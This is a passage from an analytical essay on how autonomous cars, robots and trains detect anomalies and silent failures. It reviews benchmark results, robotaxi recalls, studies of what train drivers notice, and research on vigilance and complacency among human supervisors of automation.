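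A robot's behaviour can also be compared with a simulation. In *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025) run a simulated copy of an underwater robot alongside the real one and send both the same commands. If the Mahalanobis distance between their behaviour and the normal pattern passes a threshold, a language model describes the discrepancy and a human operator confirms the cause. In one example, the compass read 35 degrees when the simulation predicted 2. The method would not detect an unexpected diver, because the simulation covers only the robot's own behaviour. The baseline also adapts to gradual changes such as currents while the operator considers the robot to be working normally, so a slow fault that the operator hasn't noticed may become part of the baseline.

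Degradation detection can count saturated pixels, measure contrast, track how many lidar pulses return, or use a classifier trained on images of fog and dirt. It suits conditions that degrade much of the image. It doesn't flag a sharp image of an unfamiliar object, and a trained classifier can miss a kind of glare absent from its training images, as may have happened in the Tesla crashes.

### How well software finds road anomalies

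Researchers test many of these ideas on street photographs that contain objects outside the training classes. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the anomalies in the Fishyscapes benchmark include aircraft, cats and sofas. The software gives each pixel an anomaly score, and two measures summarise how well the scores work.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous ones. In an image with a million normal pixels, an FPR95 of 4% means 40,000 wrongly flagged pixels. These may form one patch or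 be scattered over the whole road, so FPR95 doesn't measure how many alerts a driver would get.

Until about 2022, most methods scored pixels one at a time. PEBAL, for example, trained a network to give anomalous pixels a high energy. RbA, from 2023, classifies whole regions and treats a region as unknown if every known class rejects it. UNO followed in 2024, combining uncertainty with a learned score for things that belong to no known class. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare these with PixOOD, which looks for anomalies among a network's features, and with their own method, which builds on a large general-purpose vision model. Their figures for FPR95, where lower is better, include:

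| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 40.8% | 44.6% | not given |
| RbA (2023) | 11.6% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| UNO (2024) | 2.0% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 54.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 2.5% | 4.0% | 11.6% |

Methods have improved a lot since 2022, and those that rely on pixel-by-pixel softmax or energy alone are now mostly of historical interest. But no method leads on all three benchmarks, and PixOOD has both the best and the worst result in the table. A manufacturer that chooses a method by its Lost and Found results could find that it performs much worse on the anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan.

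Features from a model trained on both images and text can also help with recognition. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that such features raised an older method's average precision on the Lost and Found dataset from 46.0% to 69.5%. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over different thresholds. PixOOD has since reached 93.6%.

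Mu and colleagues argue that many anomaly detection methods have learned to detect odd textures instead of misplaced objects. Researchers often make training anomalies by pasting foreign objects into street scenes. But a traffic cone, for example, has an ordinary texture and is harmless on the verge but dangerous in the lane. To teach a network this difference, they made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects already present in street photographs onto the road. The network still mistakenly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains. It also performed poorly on the Lost and Found dataset, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the very small obstacles there.

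Anomaly detection also gets worse in bad weather and poor light. *ClimaOoD* (2025), which uses synthetic images, reports that all four methods tested got worse, with average precision falling by three to five points in tunnels and at night. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) reports much larger losses in rain and low light for Mask2Anomaly, then a leading method.

The results for lidar are much weaker. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 real driving scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night, with obstacles such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. The best method had an AUROC of 0.917, but its FPR95 was 32.7% and its average precision only 4.4%. It ranked anomalies above most normal points, but normal points are so numerous that most of the points it flagged were normal.

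### Objects that the detector never reports

In these benchmarks every pixel gets a score, but an object detector gives no score for a pedestrian it misses. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, explains that a deployed detector also leaves out of its output any object it detects with confidence below a set threshold.

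Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether software could detect such misses anyway. They ran a standard lidar detector on 6,019 frames from public driving recordings. In 918 of the frames, at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car had no detection within three metres of its true position. They first took the detector's highest confidence in each frame and treated a low value as a warning of a miss. This gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than chance. Their explanation is that frames with misses tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one object that is easy to detect.

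Their own monitor raised the AUROC to 0.704. It summarises activity inside the detector over four successive frames, and a small network estimates whether the detector has missed something. To catch 95% of the frames with misses, however, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the frames without any, or about 3,900 of 5,101. To catch only half of the frames with misses, it would flag 24% of the frames without misses. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it as a lightweight addition to other evidence rather than a standalone alarm.

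Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor uses outside knowledge by comparing a detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It learns to bring the two sets of features close together when the detector has found every person in a picture and to push them apart when the detector has missed someone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard collection of photographs, and 84.5% of those in the pictures that the monitor accepted as safe. The monitor's threshold was set so that it wrongly rejected about 5% of safe pictures.

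The gain is substantial, but the detector still missed about 15% of the people in the "safe" pictures. The monitor was also tested on six further collections of unfamiliar kinds of picture, including cartoons, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. On average, the detector found only 34% of the people in the pictures that the monitor accepted. For the bad-weather collection, the most relevant to driving, it found 71%, compared with 68% when a simple nearest-neighbour score was used instead of the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues expected the two sets of features to diverge whenever either model was given something new, but the monitor accepted many pictures in which the detector had missed people.

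Detectors sometimes pick up an object but don't report it because their confidence is too low. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) analyzes 15,215 misses by a drone detector that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. In 68% of them, the detector had found the drone but its confidence was below the threshold. Only 2% of the misses had no overlapping detection at any confidence. Engineers could use these low-confidence detections to warn a supervisor that something may be there, although this would also cause more false alarms. But the detector was trained to find drones, and it might respond much less to a kind of object that was not in its training data.

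### Asking whether the scene makes sense

A boat can detect a diver's flag on a buoy and steer around it, but still pass close enough to hit someone underwater. Recognizing the danger requires knowing what the flag means. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, have some of this knowledge because they were trained on enormous numbers of pictures and written descriptions.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested foundation models on a small research vessel in a Norwegian harbour. Their system has a fast alert and a slower judgement. For the alert, a model describes the camera image in one sentence, and software compares that sentence with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. The software flags the image if even the closest description is too different. The alert caught all ten anomalies in a test and wrongly flagged about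 4 of 100 normal images. The anomalies were edited pictures of things such as a burning dock. Because there were only ten, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%.

The main experiment tested the slower judgement on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. The fires and signs were AI edits of real photographs. Each model had to state the hazard, why it mattered and what to do, and another language model graded the answers against human descriptions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.87 out of 1, after running for 30 seconds. Letting it run for 59 seconds didn't raise its score. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

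The averages don't show how widely scores varied between hazards. Nearly every model did well on fires, but the best score on diver's flags was 0.62. When a model missed the flag, it sometimes still advised the boat to slow down and keep clear. An operator reading that advice might reasonably assume the model had identified the danger. Stronger models have replaced those of 2025, so current scores would probably be higher, especially on rare symbols.

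These scores measure interpretation after an alert, which is easier than noticing a hazard during an uneventful trip. In five live runs with a diver's flag, the researchers triggered the alert by hand. The vessel then selected a cautious manoeuvre and displayed its reasoning to a person on shore, who took over with a joystick. All five participants identified the anomaly to some extent and brought the boat in safely.

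However, the participants overlooked much of the information on the display. It showed the time since detection and marked the anomaly's location on a map, but people watching the camera view often missed both and were unsure when the system had first found the anomaly. Several couldn't tell whether the boat was already steering itself away or the system was only suggesting it. They found the text too long to read at such a moment and wanted the important information drawn on the camera image. The participants were insiders, and three had never driven a boat, so the findings are mainly useful as design advice.

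Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, put a similar system on an indoor patrol robot. One model captions each camera image, and a language model then classifies the scene as hazardous, in conflict with the robot's task or clear. The system's output matched a person's label in 114 of 125 trials, or 91.2%. Sotomi and colleagues call this figure both precision and accuracy, but it is only accuracy, because precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. They don't say how many of the trials contained an anomaly, so we can't tell from this figure how many hazards the robot missed.

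In a separate, more informative test on 196 images, the system caught 82 of 97 anomalies (85%) and raised 20 false alarms on 99 normal images, for an accuracy of 82%. The anomalies in the robot trials were large printed pictures that filled much of the camera's view, so they were easier to detect than a real hazard at the end of a corridor.

Answers in the 125 trials took six seconds on average and up to 25. A slow robot in a hallway may be able to wait that long, but a car at 30 metres per second covers 180 metres in six seconds. Timing started only when the robot's camera took a picture, which it did every five seconds, so a hazard could be in view for almost five seconds before the measured delay began.

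### Will better technology remove confident errors?

Developers can argue that confident errors are becoming less of a problem, and much of the evidence supports them. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) fell from about 41% to 2% in two years. Larger models also do better. In the ship study, with both models set to minimal reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5 scored 0.36 and the full version scored 0.83, and their delays differed by less than two seconds.

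Extra sensors do not always improve anomaly detection. Yan and colleagues added cameras to two lidar models. One became much better at recognising known classes on familiar data but worse at ranking anomalies under all five scoring methods they tried. The other had mixed results. They suggest that training a model to combine sensors for known classes may not preserve what distinguishes unknown objects from known ones. A separate cross-check avoids this problem, because software can stop the car for a solid obstacle without identifying it. But lidar adds little when the danger depends on what something means, as with a diver's flag or the signals on a school bus.

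Benchmarks also contain only the anomalies that researchers thought to collect or stage. Once a type of object is well known, engineers can add it to the training data, and the remaining failures will tend to involve things nobody has included yet. Progress on known anomalies is therefore encouraging, but we can't use it to predict how many silent failures a vehicle will have on the road.

Warnings can become less informative when a system makes fewer errors. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a month and flags 90 of them, leaving ten silent failures. A better version makes only ten errors, but the improvements mostly removed errors that were easy to flag, so it flags five and leaves five silent. The new version is safer, but its supervisor gets a warning for only half of the errors, instead of nine in ten, and has had far less practice at dealing with them.

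## What people notice that automation misses

A supervisor can catch a silent failure only by noticing something that the software hasn't. It's hard to tell how often this happens, because accident statistics usually don't include cases where a driver spots something odd and deals with it. Railways have some of the better records, because when something delays a train, a dispatcher writes a short account of the cause, which may include what the driver noticed.

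### What train drivers notice

In *Challenges with Driverless and Unattended Train Operations*, Jansson (2023) used these accounts to work out what drivers do when something unplanned happens. The thesis lists six kinds of task. The most common was detecting abnormalities, and the others were reporting them, inspecting, adjusting, managing passengers and responding to train orders. The accounts came from the Swedish railway network, according to Jansson's summary for a later seminar.

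*The use of human senses by train drivers to detect abnormalities* (Jansson, Fröidh and Olsson, 2023) identifies those senses from dispatchers' accounts. Drivers relied on sight most, but they also detected abnormalities through hearing, smell and the somatosensory system, which senses touch, pressure and vibration. A driver might hear something hit the underside of the train, feel a jolt on damaged track, or smell an overheated brake. Jansson and colleagues recommend that railways provide other tools for detecting abnormalities before running trains without drivers.

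These records are good evidence that drivers detect many kinds of problems in everyday service, but weaker evidence of how good they are at it. Problems that nobody notices, such as a loose panel, go unreported, so we can't work out what share of abnormalities drivers detect. Delay logs also omit anything a driver noticed that didn't delay the train. Nor can we use the logs to compare drivers with a perception system facing the same events, which might have detected some of them sooner.

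Interviews and observation can reveal things that logs never record. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies of drivers on the Helsinki metro, which the city then planned to run without drivers from 2014. The studies examined what the drivers contributed beyond moving the trains and operating the doors. The drivers anticipated, observed, interpreted and reacted to events around the train, and were an important link between other people in the system. The researchers concluded that service could get worse and safety problems could arise if the new system didn't account for these roles.

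An earlier paper by the same group, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), describes interviews with 12 people and field observation of four. The metro organisation chose the participants, and drivers facing automation have a reason to stress how much they do. The studies provide convincing evidence that the unlisted roles exist, but they don't establish how often a driver's noticing prevented an accident.

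### Noticing without being assigned to look

Much of what the Helsinki researchers found is incidental detection. It seems to depend on having a task that keeps bringing the person's attention back to the scene, and on the person having some idea of what the scene should be like, so that departures stand out.

Train drivers know in unusual detail what their routes normally look like. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British railways, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. Two of the safety staff explained that a car driver can react to signals as they appear, while a train driver has to know about signals, level crossings and station entry speeds kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks of riding in the cab, occasionally months, and ends with an exam. Someone who knows a line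 this well may notice that a fence is down or that a familiar light is out. A general-purpose perception system has no comparable knowledge unless its makers store a record of how each place normally looks.

Engineers who automate a job usually start by listing its tasks. For example, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren et al., 2026) analyses drivers' work on Sweden's Iron Ore Line to see how it would change under GoA2, where the driver mostly watches. It divides the present work into sub-processes, including shunting, the train journey, stabling and "Special Case".

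Such lists work well for actions with a clear trigger and a visible result, such as braking for a signal. Incidental detection has neither on most trips. An observer in the cab sees the driver looking ahead and writes down the assigned reason, reading the signals. Engineers can then replace that task completely. Stene (2018) explains in *Automation of the rail* that the European Train Control System can show signal information on a panel in the cab. The driver still gets every signal but has one less reason to watch the line, where a tree may have fallen. Detecting fallen trees was never listed as a separate task, so nobody decided to give it up.

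European Union rules require train drivers to be attentive to unusual occurrences in the train's behaviour, to identify signs of anomalies and to react according to their importance. Watching for anomalies is therefore partly an assigned duty, even if nobody can say in advance what drivers will find. A person can follow an instruction to watch for anything unusual, but an engineer can't test software against that instruction without first deciding which unusual things to include.

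Hunter and colleagues favour building automated railways around a list of the hazards in a given area. They asked their interviewees about the strangest thing they knew of anyone finding on a track. This is a sensible way to lengthen the list, but it can only add things that someone has already found.

### Signals for which the machine has no sensor

The simplest human advantage is a sense that the machine lacks. *Remote train driving from the driver's perspective* (2025), a Swedish experiment, tested what happens when drivers lose some sensory information. Fifteen licensed drivers took a small prototype train along a 700-metre track, once from the cab and once from a control station with video from a forward camera. Several said speed and braking were harder to judge without vibration and engine noise. One felt unsure without depth perception and side vision.

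The train and the track were the same in both runs, so the complaints probably reflect what the control station didn't convey. But the researchers collected opinions and didn't test whether drivers missed more hazards. The train also went no faster than 25 km/h, and a better station could have more cameras.

Engineers can remove much of this advantage once they know which signal matters. A microphone can pick up a bang under the train, and an accelerometer can measure a jolt more precisely than a driver can feel it. A sensor next to an axle may detect a fault long before anyone in the cab could. Jansson agrees that driverless trains need more onboard sensors but expects the main difficulty to be processing all the data to evaluate a fault accurately. A driver who hears a bang may have seen a branch on the line a moment earlier and can connect the two. Software that receives only the sound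 has to distinguish hitting a branch from hitting a person or breaking a component.

### Faults in the vehicle itself

Someone who operates a vehicle by hand also tests it continuously. If a train slows less than usual when the driver brakes, the driver learns something about the brakes or the rails without a separate check. Bainbridge described the same effect in manual plant operators. Software that controls a train can also compare the braking it commanded with the braking it got. It may do so more accurately than a person, provided its designers included the comparison and it doesn't just brake harder to make up the difference.

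Machines already detect some faults, and people respond afterwards. Railways place sensors beside the track that raise an alarm when a passing train appears to have a fault. Jansson found that freight trains were ten times more likely than passenger trains to set off an alarm, and that alarms were more frequent in colder climate zones in winter. Railways need drivers for unplanned events like these alarms. If a train has no staff, the railway has to find another way to check whether the fault is real, and it would have to do so often on a freight line in winter. Jansson concludes that a high grade of automation might not suit every line and type of train.

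### Ordinary objects with an unusual meaning

A missing sense of what a scene means is harder to make up for. A traffic cone is easy to recognise, and perception systems have seen thousands of them. A row of cones across a lane means the lane is closed, perhaps because people are working further on. A car can identify every cone correctly without inferring this from their arrangement.

Robotaxis made this kind of mistake repeatedly in 2026. In June, Waymo decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which gives Waymo's own account, describes six events in April, five of them on the same day, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active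 construction.

Waymo said the May events may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause would not be a perception error. A car that swerves between cones to avoid a slow lorry may have detected the cones, the lorry and the gap correctly but given the closure too little weight. The software's confidence in each detection would rightly be high, so a display of perceptual uncertainty would not warn the supervisor.

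NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes a plainer case of detecting a hazard without responding correctly. On faster roads, a Waymo vehicle that had detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross could slow down but still drive into the water.

The company's fix improved how the software recognised and prioritised construction zones, and slowed cars that might be in one. Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California barred the company's cars from its freeways that month. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall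 days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, describes the two recalls that followed within days, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person was directing traffic.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. At intersections, cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. That wording suggests that at least some of them had stopped first, so the software may have seen the officer but misjudged how long the instruction lasted. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light, even after the officer turns to face another car.

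In a related incident in California, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting one as a newcomer to the state. Hogan was confused, having no rule or previous example to go on, but guessed that the police wanted everyone to stay behind the car. Hogan argues that driving is a social behaviour as much as a matter of rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

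Zoox had a different problem with a fire, which Quartz (2026) places in Las Vegas, citing the company's report to the regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June an empty Zoox vehicle met heavy smoke that hid an emergency scene with no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker, and the emergency crew put out cones to block two of the three lanes.

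Smoke obscures a camera's view, but it also signals that something is burning and that firefighters may be nearby. A person who notices the smoke can know to stay out without seeing any firefighters. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles in July and added smoke detection in the update, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The update should help with smoke but may do little for other unfamiliar signs of an emergency. A week before the recall, the top US road-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

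The recalls show that software misjudges scenes whose meaning is clear to most people. They don't show that people are safer at roadworks, because human drivers also end up in closed lanes and recall reports don't count those errors. Unusually, though, seven cars made the same mistake on the same day, presumably because they were running the same software in the same circumstances. Seven human drivers would probably not all have misread the cones, and seeing the first one go wrong might have warned those behind. But Waymo could send a correction to its whole fleet in two weeks, which nobody can do for human drivers.

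Vision-language models may narrow this gap if they become fast enough to use at freeway speeds, but the car would still have to give their output enough weight when choosing what to do.

### Signs of what is about to happen

Some of the most useful things people notice are not yet dangerous. In the study *Beyond object identification*, train drivers described aloud how they judged the risk of a collision. Most of the concepts they used referred to possible obstacles, but they also relied heavily on context. They reasoned about people differently from objects, paying a lot of attention to what a person was doing and their apparent state of mind. A man in work clothes standing beside the track and facing the train poses a different risk from a teenager at the same spot looking at a phone, even though a detector might label both as "person, 2 metres from the rail".

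Anticipation matters especially on railways because trains take so long to stop. If a train slows at a steady rate, then

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs 1,000 metres to stop, which is often further than the driver can see. If the driver waits until someone is on the track, it may be too late to stop. Becoming suspicious ten seconds earlier gives the driver another 400 metres in which to sound the horn or begin to slow down.

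Software also predicts people's movements, at least in cars, and it can follow many people at once. But drivers also describe inferring what someone knows or intends, which may not show in that person's movement until late. We can't tell from the drivers' accounts how often these inferences were right. People tend to remember the times a bad feeling proved correct and forget the others, so a study that compared drivers' predictions with what happened next would be better evidence than their own descriptions.

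Even a good observer may get no early sign of a hazard. Stene cites records of nearly 2,000 collisions between trains and animals in Norway every year, and a driver can do very little when a moose steps out of the trees. Better drainage would also have helped more than a more watchful driver at Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train derailed after running over debris washed onto the line. Hunter and colleagues think early detection of the debris was impractical because of the shape of the landscape and the quality of the signalling information there.

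### What people miss

One well-documented weakness of people as detectors is that they miss more targets when targets are rare, as anomalies usually are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely found anything gave up on each image sooner, and many moved on before they would have found the tool.

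Real anomalies are much rarer than one view in a hundred, so a person watching for them could plausibly do even worse. Software with a fixed threshold will respond to a given image the same way on the first day as after a year without an anomaly. But rarity harms software during training, because developers have few examples of rare things. Rare objects are therefore difficult for both people and software to detect, which may limit how often one catches what the other misses.

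The other weakness is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. In the last set of scans, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

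This result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on incidental detection. The radiologists were skilled and attending closely to the images, and the anomaly was large. But they were searching for small pale spots, and a dark gorilla was irrelevant to that task. Drivers may notice some anomalies more easily, because they have to find a clear path and anything in the path interferes with that. A mattress in the lane should then be easier to notice than a person in trouble on the verge. The result also implies that a supervisor whose eyes are on the road may still miss what is there.

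*Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (2025) describes a simulator study in which 43 drivers had to react to stationary objects of varying size and contrast on the track. In *When Something Is in the Way*, which reports an experiment of the same design, drivers took significantly longer to detect smaller objects and those with lower contrast. Participants told to react to objects expect some to appear, so drivers on a normal shift would probably respond more slowly.

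A small grey object on grey ballast at dusk is close to the worst case for a human driver. Lidar provides its own light and measures shape, so it depends much less on visible contrast, and a thermal camera can detect a warm body in complete darkness. Fog can reduce the advantage these sensors have at night.

People also make mistakes in the routine part of the job, which automation does well. Stene reports that the most common cause of fatal train accidents in Europe is a train passing a signal at danger, followed by signalling or dispatching errors and by speeding. Automatic protection can prevent many of these, so a railway could lose some incidental detection and still become safer overall.

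Driverless metros have an excellent record, but it is weak evidence of how well an unattended train would detect anomalies on an open railway with level crossings, animals and trespassers. By 2016 there were 55 fully automated lines in 37 cities, and apart from incidents at platforms and on the track, Stene counts only one operational accident, in Osaka, where a train failed to stop at the end of the line and a few dozen passengers were injured. These metros generally run on closed tracks, often underground, and nearly 80% of their stations have platform doors that keep people and objects off the line. Their builders therefore removed most of the anomalies that a train on an open railway would have to detect.

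## What happens to human noticing when autonomy is added

Train drivers notice a broken fence or an odd vibration largely because they are driving. When software drives instead, they may notice less for several reasons. Automation may cut them off from sights, sounds and vibrations. It may leave them so little to do that their alertness fades, or free them to attend to something else. Some people keep watching the road but expect the machine to deal with whatever appears on it. Skill may also fade through disuse.

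Researchers often describe all of these as being "out of the loop". *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses more careful terms from earlier work by Merat and colleagues. A driver who controls the vehicle and monitors the road is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who doesn't monitor is out of the loop, even if they are steering. The driver of a Level 2 car must stay at least on the loop, and much of the evidence concerns whether people can.

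### Less to see, hear and feel

Drivers who tried operating a train remotely in Sweden missed the vibration and engine noise of the cab. A supervisor who stays on board still gets both, but can learn less from them. For example, a supervisor may feel the train slow down without knowing how hard the software braked, and so may not recognise a weak response to the brakes.

Dressler and colleagues expect a similar loss for GoA2 drivers, who mostly watch. They completed their report in March 2026 for Europe's Rail, the European Union's research partnership with the rail industry. Drivers would have to recognise anomalies from the cab displays and the view ahead, often with less direct feedback than they get now. The report also cites earlier work suggesting that drivers of such trains concentrate more on the train's systems than on the track. A driver reading a panel may spot a software fault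 sooner but miss a tree on the line.

Automation may also reduce the need for drivers and traffic controllers to talk to each other. A driver who no longer calls the control room about routine matters has fewer chances to mention a gate that looked open.

### Long watches with little to do

Researchers have found a vigilance decrement in people who watch for network intrusions, supervise industrial processes or drive semi-automatic (GoA2) trains. The railway findings are the most relevant here because a driver may go hours without having to intervene.

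Hunter and McDermid (2022), in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines*, describe two incidents on the London Underground in 2018. In January, a train at Notting Hill Gate dragged a passenger caught in its doors about 75 metres along the platform and 15 metres into the tunnel, seriously injuring her. Investigators cited research in which people doing undemanding, repetitive work reacted faster but paid less attention and made more errors. In September, a Jubilee line train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open, reaching 62 km/h with about 30 passengers on board, none of whom fell out. The driver told investigators that he had "zoned out" and made "rushed decisions" about a door problem at the previous station. The investigators thought that the sudden change from low to high workload, fatigue or low blood sugar had probably made it harder for him to cope.

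Hunter and McDermid attribute both incidents to microsleeps (brief, involuntary lapses into sleep), but the passages they quote from the investigations are better evidence of inattention than of sleep. A handful of incidents also can't show that GoA2 drivers miss more than other drivers, since the paper gives no error rate for either group. The paper also cites trials in which the time drivers needed to take over rose more steeply during the day under GoA2 than under manual driving. That is stronger evidence, but some of the trials, as Hunter and McDermid point out, involved extreme monotony over a short period, while working drivers experience milder monotony every day for years.

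Dressler and colleagues expect that GoA2 drivers on an ordinary railway, such as Sweden's Iron Ore Line, would make fewer decisions, but that a larger share of those decisions would be critical to safety. They also predict boredom, fatigue, complacency, slower reactions and loss of skill.

One of the skills at risk is route knowledge, which helps a driver recognise that a familiar place looks wrong. Drivers trained to supervise automation may also get out of practice at supervising if few of their railway's trains have automation.

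These predictions come from a desk analysis supplemented by observations of current work, and Dressler and colleagues want them tested in workshops or field observations. Another part of the project ran a simulation with a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller in the Netherlands. The controllers' workload rose because the automation's information didn't fit their existing software and procedures. Automation may therefore leave the driver with too little to do while adding work in the control room.

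### Attention goes to other work

People also miss failures when they are busy, so boredom can't explain every lapse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand. An automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to catch any that it missed.

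For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so time on watch alone can't explain the result. The participants were able to monitor the routine, but many stopped monitoring it enough when they also had two other tasks to do.

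Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, a name that implies a fault in the person. But a supervisor who checks less often may be making a sensible choice. Checking is worthwhile when

probability of an error × harm that the check would prevent > cost of neglecting other work

If a system improves from one error in 100 operations to one in 1,000, each check is worth a tenth as much, so a busy person should check less. Even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency in the strict sense, which means checking less often than the error rate warrants.

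The 1993 experiment partly addresses this objection. Some of the people with constant reliability had an automated routine that was always poor, so they had good reason to keep checking it. Constant reliability still led to worse detection, which suggests that people relax when a machine is predictable, not only when it is good. Participants whose routine varied in reliability were regularly reminded that it could fail.

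Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it. The review links complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. It treats the two as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention, rather than treating complacency as a distinct mental state.

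How much the machine does also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to study the "degree of automation". This rises when a machine moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions, or when it does more of the work at any of these stages. A car that highlights a pedestrian on a screen has a lower degree of automation than one that brakes for the pedestrian.

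Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced people's awareness of the situation and made them worse at recovering when the automation failed. Designers who judge a system by its routine performance will therefore tend to choose the degree of automation that leaves its supervisor least prepared for a failure.

### Watching the obstacle and waiting for the car

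Some drivers supervising an automated car crash while looking straight at the hazard. The best evidence comes from three Volvo test-track experiments, in which Victor and colleagues studied 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers supervised a car for 30 minutes on a rural test road near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The supervised car performed very reliably because a safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation.

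The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits. They had given 16 drivers written instructions and taught the other 60 in a classroom, with examples of situations in which a driver would have to intervene, such as an object in the lane. The drivers knew they could steer or brake at any time. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often received a reminder, which became more insistent if ignored.

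After half an hour, the test car came over a crest and a stationary object became visible about 206 metres ahead, or 11 seconds away. The object was a garbage bag for some drivers and an inflatable car for others. The car in front then hid the object until swerving out of the lane with about three seconds left. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the experiment required it, their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented these crashes.

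Pipkorn and colleagues later timed each driver's reactions from the video. Of those who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made little difference, with 9 of 30 crashing under that rule and 12 of 46 without it. Drivers who had to hold the wheel also did not steer significantly earlier. Holding the wheel may still help in other emergencies, such as when a car suddenly drifts out of its lane.

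Trust made a bigger difference. After the drive, the researchers asked each driver how far they had trusted the automation to handle the situation.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| Median first sign of surprise, before reaching the object | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Median start of steering, before reaching the object | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

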